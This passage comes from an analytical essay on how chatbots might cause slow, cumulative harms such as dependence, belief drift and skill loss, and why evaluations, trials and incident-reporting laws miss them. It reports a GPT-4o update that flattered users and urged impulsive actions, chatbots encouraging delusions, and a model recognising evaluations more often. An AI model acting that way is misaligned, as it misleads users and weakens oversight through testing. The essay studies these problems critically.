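Most tests use static prompts, but some behaviour, such as a model talking as if it had human desires, appears only after a few turns. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that when testers do use longer dialogues, they often play an attacker trying to extract something forbidden. An attacker is a poor model of a student asking for advice about a landlord. OpenAI's newer simulations partly address this objection, because the dialogue develops in response to the model and some of it concerns reliance, but the simulated users are still adversarial.

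Tests also tend to treat all users as one person. People differ in age, expertise and state of mind, and models adapt to them, sometimes in unwanted ways. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which models refused dangerous requests more or less often depending on who the user seemed to be. These differences matter even more for slow harms, because the same friendly reply may be harmless to someone with a full social life but keep a lonely person at home. Separate tests for teenagers help a little, but test sets contain only the kinds of messages a lonely person might write, so they don't measure how the replies affect lonely people.

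The remaining objection concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A grader can measure toxicity by reading a message because toxicity is a property of the text, but dependence and changed beliefs are conditions of the user. A grader may correctly identify a reply as manipulative without learning whether it would change anyone's decision. In one of the paper's scenarios, a person relies on an empathetic chatbot for mental-health support and therefore puts off getting professional help. Every reply in that conversation could be kind and accurate, so grading the transcript would not reveal that the person had delayed getting help.

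Ibrahim and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state how they expect a particular model behaviour to affect people, then measure both the behaviour and its effect. To measure the effect, they suggest tracking people's beliefs and feelings, their actions during and after the conversation, and the quality of what they produce with the model. Evaluators could get this evidence from chat logs, controlled studies or simulated users, which differ in cost and realism. Company logs show real behaviour at scale, but they are private and don't easily reveal causes.

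The paper makes an argument about methods, and the student it describes is imaginary. It gives good reasons to think that a model could pass every test and still harm people slowly, but it does not show that any model has done so.

### The end of the conversation

Morrin criticises many mental-health tests for grading only the end of a conversation. In one test Morrin describes, the user mentions losing a job and then asks for a list of bridges over 25 metres tall. The grader checks whether the model recognised the possible suicide risk and withheld the list. This is a sensible test of an acute hazard, because a single reply could cause the harm. But when a user becomes more and more certain of a delusion over several weeks, there may be no single harmful reply to grade. A model could agree with the delusion eleven times, suggest a doctor on the twelfth turn and get full marks from a grader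 who read only the ending.

Morrin compares this to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice. Medical schools offer a better model, since their examiners watch a trainee doctor's whole interview with an actor playing a patient and judge more than the last sentence.

Scoring each turn would show when a conversation starts to go wrong. In OpenAI's 40-turn test, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version stayed more stable. A single average would have hidden that difference. Scoring each turn only requires more grading, so researchers can do it without recruiting anyone.

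Clinicians can't reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people may write nearly the same words when one is calm and the other is close to a crisis, and Morrin observes that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin wants researchers to ask people directly, after a short conversation, how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could then find out how the person slept that night.

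These measurements would be a large improvement, but most cover minutes or hours, so they would suit a belief that becomes firmer during a conversation better than a skill that fades over half a year. For longer periods, Morrin proposes that patients donate their transcripts and that researchers, with consent, link them to health records. That would have to happen after release. Morrin still wants end-point checks for acute hazards.

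### Replacement before the results arrive

A developer that wanted to run a proper trial before each release would have almost no time for it between releases. OpenAI published four safety reports in 75 days: the GPT-6 Astra report on 3 September 2026; *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October; *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October; and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Two of the three gaps between these reports were too short for a four-week trial.

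A six-month trial of GPT-6 Astra that began on its release date would end in March 2027, more than three months after its successor came out. The developer could keep the old model running for the participants, but the results would apply to a model that many users had stopped using. Delaying each release by six months would solve the problem but give competitors time to get ahead.

Automated tests fit this schedule because testers can rerun them on each new version. Both October reports include the simulated mental-health conversations and MentalHealthBench, a set of tests that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most evaluations in this field have concentrated on emergencies. It intends the new tests, which also evaluate replies, to cover a wider range of conversations, including those about everyday stress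 and difficult relationships.

Updates to a released model leave even less time to test each version. In the year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, so a year-long trial of GPT-4o would have covered several versions.

### How many people a trial would need

A short trial also has to be enormous, because an effect that builds up slowly starts out tiny. To compare two groups of equal size, researchers need roughly

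people per group = 16 / e²

where e is the effect in SD. This gives them an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

The 16 comes from how much averages vary by chance. If each group has n people, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(2/n) SD. Researchers normally count a difference as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect e equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7/e², which rounds to 16/e².

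The table applies the formula to the earlier example of a daily push of 0.01 SD with 2% recovery, using the effects before rounding.

| Length of trial | Effect in SD | People needed per group | Total days of participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| 28 days | 0.22 | About 340 | About 19,000 |
| 180 days | 0.49 | About 70 | About 24,000 |

The longer trials need far fewer participant-days in total. Real trials need more people than calculated here because some drop out, but measuring everyone at the start can reduce the number needed. When scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, for example, adjusting for the first score cuts the required number by about half.

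The effect may also be concentrated in a few people. If only one user in ten is susceptible and the rest don't change, the average effect is a tenth as large and the trial needs a hundred times as many people. At six months, that means about 7,000 people per group instead of 70.

A large company could easily recruit 320,000 people. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users, so a one-day trial of this size would involve about 0.03% of them. However, the company's A/B tests look at ratings, preferences between two replies and patterns of use, none of which measures loneliness or skill. A one-day result, however precise, also can't show whether the effect will build up or fade.

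An A/B test also lacks a group of non-users. It compares people on the new version with people on the old one, so it shows no difference if both versions make people equally dependent. Scores that compare a model with its predecessor have the same weakness. They can show that a release made things worse, but not that the product was harmful all along. To detect that, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to go without the chatbot, or at least to use it much less.

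Rare harms require a different calculation. If researchers follow n people and none of them comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It answers the question of how high a rate p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The rule also applies to tests of text. In the audit by Steel and colleagues, none of the roughly 30 English-language attacks on Anthropic's Haiku model succeeded. That is a good result, but it is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 10%.

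Trials with people have more serious limits. If 340 people used a chatbot for four weeks and none became psychotic, the researchers could rule out only rates above about 1 in 110. Suppose prolonged use caused a breakdown in 1 in 10,000 people a year, or 100,000 people among a billion users. Researchers would have to follow 30,000 users for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. One case would be little evidence that the chatbot was responsible, because some people have breakdowns anyway. If the background rate were also 1 in 10,000, so that chatbot use doubled the risk, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

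### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests and pleased the users who tried it. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn a high reward, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

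The automated tests generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the release process. Managers relied on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease.

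The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings produces a more flattering model, which then gets higher ratings in the test. Testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it focused too much on short-term feedback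 and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The sycophancy was visible in the model's replies, so a test for it could have caught it before release. OpenAI noticed the problem within three days, long before anyone could have measured a lasting change in users. The episode is therefore not an example of a slow harm that the tests missed, but it does show that people in short trials may approve of a behaviour that the developer soon judges harmful. It also suggests that a milder version could have lasted much longer, because an update that made the model only slightly more agreeable might have earned the same good ratings without drawing public complaints over the weekend.

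*Position* explains why developers keep relying on such ratings. Thumbs-up ratings arrive within seconds and in huge numbers. It is hard to observe whether someone regrets a decision six months later, and even harder to tell which of several hundred replies is to blame. Machine-learning researchers call this a credit-assignment problem. It affects training as well as testing, so the same preference for immediate approval can shape a model and then help it pass its tests.

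After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and in some cases let volunteers try a model earlier. These changes should make a repeat less likely, though volunteers who try a model for a week or two can't report what it does to them in a year.

### Screening for causes

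Tests before release can't detect slow harm itself, but they can detect some of its likely causes, so developers can act before the harm appears. Water companies test for lead without waiting to see whether children develop more slowly. Similarly, a developer who suspects that flattery distorts people's beliefs can measure flattery in a new model and reduce it before anyone uses the model.

OpenAI's reliance scores show that such screening can change a model's behaviour considerably. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, although they still sometimes struggle with less clear-cut requests, such as fiction or role-play about suicide. If replies that encourage dependence do cause it, reducing the number of those replies should reduce dependence.

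Testing for lead works because decades of research have linked it to harm in people. For most chatbot behaviours, a link to harm is still a hypothesis. A better model might reduce b, the daily push in the accumulation formula, but b is measured in SD of change in a person, and a release test measures only text. The test also can't estimate the recovery rate d, which depends on the person and their surroundings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that researchers first use experiments with people to find out which patterns of text change them, so that developers can then test every new model cheaply for those patterns.

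Current scores don't measure how much exposure to harmful responses an ordinary user gets. OpenAI warns that its error rates don't represent average use, because it built the tests from difficult cases. A model that fails 2% of those cases might encourage reliance in one ordinary conversation in a thousand or in almost none. Scores can also improve without an equal improvement in real use. Morrin points out that once developers train on a fixed set of prompts, a model's results on those prompts become less informative. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

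Displacement is the hardest cause to screen for, because the assistant's text contains nothing a grader could penalize. An assistant that writes excellent essays, never flatters anyone and encourages its users to see their friends could get a perfect score on every test described here, even if its users had stopped writing for themselves.

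## Why incident reports do not detect slow harms

If a release test misses a harm, people can still report it once the model is in use. Users, doctors, journalists and companies write incident reports, and some governments now require them. But someone first has to notice the harm, connect it with the AI system and decide that it counts as an incident. A slow harm can go unreported because any of these steps can fail.

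### From a harm to a report

The bromide poisoning case was fairly easy to detect and report. The man was obviously ill, a blood test identified the poison, and he told his doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT. The doctors published a case report, journalists covered it, and the AI Incident Database now has an entry on it.

The student who takes every decision to a chatbot is much less likely to appear in an incident database. The change takes six months, so the student never feels very different from the day before. The student may also like the chatbot and think the habit is sensible. Someone whose writing has got worse may not find out while an assistant still helps them write. Belief drift is probably the hardest change to notice, because people who have changed their minds usually think they have learned something. Friends may notice sooner, but they don't see the conversations.

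Even if the student does start to worry, the chatbot is only one possible cause, along with exams, a break-up or a move to a new city. Doctors can measure bromide in blood, but they have no such test for the effects of six months of advice. The chat log contains hundreds of reasonable replies, none of which is obviously the cause. The student may also have used several models, perhaps from more than one company.

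Evidence can also disappear. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, recognises that information about what led to an incident is often scattered, and that some of it may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. It therefore asks companies to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, which would also help with slow harms.

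Even when someone suspects the chatbot of causing harm, nobody may have a reason to file a report. A user who values the tool won't complain about it. Companies' legal deadlines for reporting start when they discover an incident. If a developer's monitoring shows signs of emotional reliance in 1% of conversations all year, the developer has learned something important, but there is no particular day on which it discovered an incident.

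Public databases are also selective. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that the OECD's monitor finds its incidents in the news, although the organisation plans to let people submit their own. Journalists generally need a particular person to whom something happened, so they are unlikely to report on a student who has become less decisive over several months.

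The form that Perset and colleagues propose could be used to report a slow harm. Only seven of its 29 fields are compulsory, and the date of the first known occurrence is optional. Submitters can choose psychological harm as the type and describe the AI system as a contributing factor. But the form has no field for how long or how often the person had used the system. Unless the submitter mentions this in the description, a reader can't tell whether the harm followed one conversation or many.

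### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

- access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or bodily injury
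- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from its developer's control.

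A chatbot that slowly makes its users dependent meets none of these conditions. The words "single incident" alone would exclude it, but removing them would change little. In July 2025 the bill's wording was still "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A course of conduct could include months of conversations, but that version also required a dangerous capability from a similar list, which did not include flattery.

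SB 53 also excludes most acute harm to individual users. Even if everything in the Raine family's complaint is true, Adam Raine's death would not be a critical safety incident, because one person died and the model did nothing on the law's list. This exclusion fits the law's purpose, since legislators wrote it for catastrophes. California has a separate law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243.

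The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definition, including the threshold of 50 people, the "single incident" wording and the list of conduct. Developers have 72 hours to report after they conclude, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states' reporting forms must include the date of the incident, which a slow harm doesn't have.

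The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to outcomes that include death or serious harm to a single person's health. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains the reporting duty for high-risk systems, serious harm includes a psychological illness that impairs day-to-day functioning, so severe dependence might qualify.

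The Act doesn't define "incident", and the Commission interprets it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a misclassification, a large drop in accuracy, temporary downtime or unexpected behaviour. ChatGPT might well have deviated in this sense in April 2025, when it became much more flattering than its developer intended. But this interpretation doesn't cover warmth, agreeableness and constant availability that a developer deliberately designed into a chatbot.

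EU law on medical devices defines an incident more broadly than the AI Act does. Its definition, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, includes "any undesirable side-effect", and the AI Act's definition contains nothing similar. A side effect can occur when a product works exactly as intended, so the medical device definition would suit dependence and loss of skill much better.

Another problem is the Commission's causal test, under which an incident caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in its concrete form without the incident. This is close to deleting one interaction and asking whether the harm remains. If the incident is a single conversation, a cumulative harm fails the test by definition. It could pass if a regulator treated months of unintended flattery as one long incident, which the draft does not clearly rule out.

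Slow harm could also be recorded as an acute incident. Suppose the operators of an electricity grid have relied on a high-risk AI system for years, and one of them makes a fatal mistake while running the grid by hand during an outage. The company would have to report the death, and the outage would be the obvious incident. The investigation might mention the operators' loss of skill, but that loss would not have triggered the report.

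The European Commission's draft guidance applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. When the Commission released the draft, it expected the rules to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which run most of the popular chatbots, have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the code of practice describes one way to meet it.

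Companies that sign the code agree to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and to give users a way to report them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report must contain a timeline, a chain of events and a root cause analysis. Companies must submit it within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and can add to it later. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy group ALLAI, lists serious harm to a person's health among the harms to report, and indicates that reasonable suspicion can be enough to start the reporting period. A company could therefore report that a user had a breakdown after months of conversations without first proving that its model was responsible, but it would have more trouble describing the root cause.

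The OECD's definition of an AI incident fits slow harm best. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) count as an incident any "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm through an AI system's development, use or malfunction. Harm from ordinary use therefore counts even if the system worked as intended. Harm to health includes harm to mental health. They also state that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and that they chose the wording to allow for this.

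Their explanation still doesn't quite describe the student, whose conversations individually did no harm and so were not small incidents. But the words "circumstance" and "use" are broad enough to include a habit. The list of harms is a more important limit. It covers health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment, so dependence that makes someone ill would count, but a gradual loss of writing ability or a change in political opinions usually would not. The definition also doesn't oblige anyone to report incidents, because the OECD only offers it for governments to adopt.

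| Text | What has to happen | Could it cover a cumulative harm? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Mass harm from a "single incident", or one of three other events involving a large model | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious illness or another listed harm | Rarely, if the system departed from its planned behaviour |
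| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most advanced models | Possibly, if it seriously damages someone's health |
| OECD definition | An "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to a listed harm | Yes, if it damages health or causes another listed harm |

### Why common conditions hide an increase

A better definition would not be enough, because many suspected slow harms are also common among people who have never used a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot has one million users, and 5% of them, or 50,000, would become depressed within a year even without it. If the chatbot raises the risk by a tenth, there will be 55,000 cases.

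Nobody can tell which 5,000 patients are the extra ones, because they have the same symptoms as the others, many of whom also used the chatbot in the weeks before they became ill. For any one patient, the chance that they would not have become ill without the chatbot is 5,000 in 55,000, or about 9%, so a doctor who blamed it in every case would usually be wrong.

Suppose ten of the million users develop a condition that normally affects one person in a million each year. If the chatbot had no effect, the chance of seeing ten or more cases would be about 1 in 9 million.

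| | Depression | Very rare condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the chatbot | 50,000 | 1 |
| Cases that occur | 55,000 | 10 |
| Extra cases | 5,000 | 9 |
| Chance that a given case is an extra one | 9% | 90% |

The chatbot does over 500 times as much damage through depression as through the rare condition, but only the rare condition would attract attention. Doctors are also more likely to look for a cause when an illness is rare, as bromide poisoning is today.

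The extra 5,000 cases of depression are not too few to detect. Random variation in a total of 50,000 is only about 220 in either direction, so a researcher who knew the exact background rate and could count every case would see the increase immediately. Incident reports provide neither. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = users × yearly rate of the condition × share of cases that someone reports

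Suppose that a case must pass four stages to be reported: someone notices the harm, blames the chatbot, judges that the harm meets a definition and files a report. If one in five cases passes each stage, one case in 625 leads to a report. There would be 80 reports in a year if the chatbot were harmless and 88 if it caused the extra 5,000 cases. A total of 80 varies by about 9 from year to year by chance, so an increase of 8 would be too small to detect.

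Publicity could produce the same increase. If a television documentary made people 10% more likely to report their depression, the total would rise from 80 to 88 with no change in how many people were ill. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that some themes get a growing share of coverage, while others come and go or decline. A database that draws on the news will show these swings in attention along with any real changes in harm.

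The background rate is also uncertain. To recognise a 10% increase, from 5% to 5.5%, researchers would have to know the rate among comparable people to within half a percentage point. Chatbot users may be younger or lonelier than average, and either difference could account for that half point. Cohort studies and clinical surveillance, which follow whole groups of people and not just those who report a problem, can handle this uncertainty much better.

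### Vioxx and heart attacks

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck began selling as Vioxx in 1999, is a well-documented example of a drug whose harm was hard to detect from individual reports. It raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of its users were older patients with arthritis, and heart attacks are common at that age. A doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

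The first strong warning came from a trial by Bombardier and colleagues (2000), in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. No group took a placebo, so the trial could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them.

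A later trial, planned to last three years, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people to find out whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel (Bresalier et al., 2005). Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 people per year. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after more than five years on the market.

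At those rates, a doctor with 100 such patients would see about six events in four years if they took the drug and three if they did not. Few doctors could notice the difference, since the number varies by chance and nothing about a particular heart attack shows that rofecoxib caused it. Yet Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease across the United States.

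The case is good evidence that a high background rate can hide a large harm, but much weaker evidence that the harm built up over time. Bresalier and colleagues originally wrote that the difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment. The journal later published a correction withdrawing that statement because the statistical evidence for it was weaker than they had reported.

A chatbot's effect on depression could be harder to find than rofecoxib's effect on heart attacks. Rofecoxib almost doubled the risk of a heart attack, which has a date and a fairly clear diagnosis. Graham and colleagues could also use medical records to see who had taken the drug. Chatbot companies hold the records of who used their product and how much, separately from the hospital records of who became ill.

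### Deaths, hospital stays and lawsuits

Most publicly known chatbot cases have involved a death, a hospital admission or a lawsuit. A death avoids many of the obstacles to reporting because it has a date, relatives look for an explanation and may read the chat log, and a family that blames the company can sue. The dependence alleged in the Raine complaint had lasted weeks or months but became public only after Adam Raine died. If he had recovered, his conversations would probably have stayed private.

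Allan Brooks's case is a partial exception, since his three weeks of delusion ended without a death. But he eventually realised that his formula was worthless, which gave him something definite to report, and he had the transcript as evidence. People who never realise that their beliefs were false don't come forward.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) collects 18 documented cases in which chatbots appeared to contribute to severe psychological harm, three for each of six outcomes: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The researchers chose these outcomes because documented cases were available. Some of these outcomes develop slowly, so cumulative harm does sometimes get into the public record, at least once it is severe. None of the six is a loss of skill or a gradual change in someone's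 opinions.

The researchers picked three cases of each outcome, so their collection can't show how common the outcomes are. Homicide and depression each make up a sixth of it, although depression is vastly more common in the population. This is reasonable because the cases were meant for generating realistic tests. The researchers turned the 18 cases into 2,160 fictional scenarios and tested four models on them. A language model graded the replies and rated 37% as making further harm more likely.

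Tests of this kind can help developers prevent the next severe case, but their scenarios come from incident records, so they leave out harms that nobody has documented. The grader also saw only a description of the scenario and the latest exchange. The researchers left out the earlier conversation so that the grader would judge each turn independently, but this makes gradual escalation harder to see.

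Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that companies fix safety problems only after documented harm. They point out that Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to fictional characters, introduced suicide-prevention features after a lawsuit. OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance are a partial counterexample, because they address a slow harm and don't require anyone to have died. But OpenAI introduced them two months after the Raine family sued, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it.

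Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. The complaints describe ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and helping with or failing to discourage suicide and violence. Most of these harms have an identifiable victim or event. States can often sue over a company's general conduct, so these cases might reveal internal evidence about long-term use, but so far the claims are allegations.

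Lawsuits are a poor sample of what happened, even in the cases they cover. The plaintiff's lawyers choose the worst messages from a log that may contain thousands of harmless ones, while the company's lawyers have an incentive to choose the harmless ones. A court can decide whether a company is responsible for one person's death without learning anything about the average user.

These filters can hide mild harm that may affect many people, and they can make rare tragedies look more typical than they are. They can also make a product look responsible for harm it didn't cause. The World Health Organization estimates the global suicide rate at roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 90,000 of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect, and some of them would have discussed their despair with it. A list of such deaths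 can't establish whether ChatGPT raises the rate. Even if it raised the rate by 5%, adding 4,500 deaths a year, most of the families would have no reason to suspect a chatbot.

Individual cases can still be strong evidence of acute harm, where investigators can point to a particular message. If a log shows that a chatbot gave a teenager specific instructions shortly before a death, investigators don't need a background rate to see that the answer was dangerous. A cluster of similar stories can also prompt research, as reports of delusional users have done.

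### Overreliance in the incident records

Incident databases do capture some effects that may take time. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) searched 1,339 records from the AI Incident Database, covering 2015 to 2025, for cases where people had relied on an AI system without checking or supervising it properly. Three language models classified each record, and a case counted only if all three agreed. One of the researchers then checked a sample of the results. Overreliance cases grew in number as AI use spread and made up a sustained share of all incidents throughout the decade.

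That is evidence against the view that incident reports capture only technical failures and malicious use. If the share is accurate, people who file reports do notice when human judgement has failed. The requirement for agreement may have made the count too low, because many records are short news summaries that don't mention whether anyone checked the system's output.

However, Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" for single failures of judgement, such as accepting a wrong answer. They distinguish it from "overdependence", a pattern that develops through extended use, in which people let AI replace their own judgement and learning. The two can reinforce each other, but either can occur alone. The incident count covers only overreliance, and it includes all kinds of AI systems, not just chatbots.

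Some of these single failures probably result from a slow process. A person who has found an assistant reliable for months may gradually stop checking it, until an error gets through and someone reports it. A rise in such errors could be a useful warning, but the database doesn't record how often people relied on AI without mishap, so the rise could mean that users have become more careless or that there are more users. A steady share of all incidents doesn't show which explanation is right either, because the share also depends on how many incidents of other kinds people report.

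Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that known cases of harm are often isolated and that there is little systematic evidence so far. They attribute this partly to the lack of good ways to measure overreliance. They argue, defensibly, that researchers should take precautions before the evidence is complete, particularly against long-term harms such as loss of skill.

One example is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented. The mistake was easy to report because anyone could look up the cases and find that they did not exist. To learn whether the lawyers had become less careful about checking sources over the previous year, or could no longer write the brief without help, someone would have had to test them before and after they started using the model.

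## Evidence on dependence and relationships

Since 2025, several research teams have followed chatbot users for two weeks to a year, providing some direct evidence on dependence and relationships. The best test of whether repetition matters is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which compared people who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks with people who talked to it only once.

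The researchers also controlled the dose, meaning how strongly the chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship. They used Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, and trained a steering vector for it. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding this vector made the replies warmer, with jokes, simulated emotions, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user, while subtracting it made them cold and formal. Each participant got one of five strengths, from −1 (the coldest) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (the warmest).

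Steering a model is more complicated than giving it written instructions, but users cannot override it as easily. When test messages included a request for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The four-week trial began with 2,028 adults who matched the UK population on age, gender and race. Each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss emotional and personal topics and half to debate UK policy, and they gave half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later.

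### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always, as when a gambler keeps playing a game they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which they assessed by asking people once a week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Each scale ran from 0 to 100.

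In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. People had become slightly bored with the warm versions and had come to like the cold ones better, and the two changes contributed about equally to the narrowing. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

Over the whole month, separation distress was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week on average across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones, while people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. This pattern fits the definition of dependence, in which enjoyment falls while desire rises.

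The rise in distress is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks, because most of it came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People may feel sad when any pleasant routine ends, such as an evening class, without being dependent on it. The difference between the warm and cold versions is more convincing, because all participants were about to lose the chatbot, whichever version they used.

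Attachment peaked when the warmth vector was at half strength. People liked the warmest version less and became less attached to it, perhaps because a program that claims a life story is off-putting. A developer who toned down an overbearing chatbot could therefore make its users more attached to it. From tests of 100 models, Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as the trial's model at a strength of 0.28, not far below the peak. The vector also made the trial's model more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

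Whether the chatbot remembered past conversations made little difference to attachment, which counts against the idea that such memory is why bonds grow over time. Even people whose chatbot had no memory thought the warm versions were more tailored to them.

### One conversation or twenty

Some effects appeared after a month of conversations but not after a single session. After four weeks, people who had talked to a warm version of the AI rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than people who had talked to a cold version. In the single-session group, the difference was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

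Beliefs about AI consciousness followed the same pattern. Most participants still thought that AI systems are not conscious, but a month with a warm version moved people 4.9 points towards believing that AI really is conscious and can feel things such as pleasure and pain. It also made AI *seem* 11 points more conscious to them. After a single session, the shift in belief about real consciousness was only 0.9 points, again indistinguishable from chance. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so people had generalized from one chatbot, possibly because the warm versions talked as if they had feelings and experiences.

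These effects may build up with repetition, but the timing of the questions allows another explanation. The four-week group answered on the day of their last conversation, whereas the single-session group answered a month after their only one. Perhaps any warm conversation shifts people's answers for a few days, and the effect had faded in the single-session group by the time they answered.

A farewell task avoids this problem. When people in both groups finished their sessions, the researchers told them that the servers would be shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time and earned no extra pay. After a month, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the single-session group. Even here, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one session or twenty. Both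 groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may like chatbots more to begin with.

The goodbyes also make it less clear that warmth is the cause. After a month, the half-strength version produced the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also produced many, so the warm and cold versions did not differ on average.

### One extra person in 23

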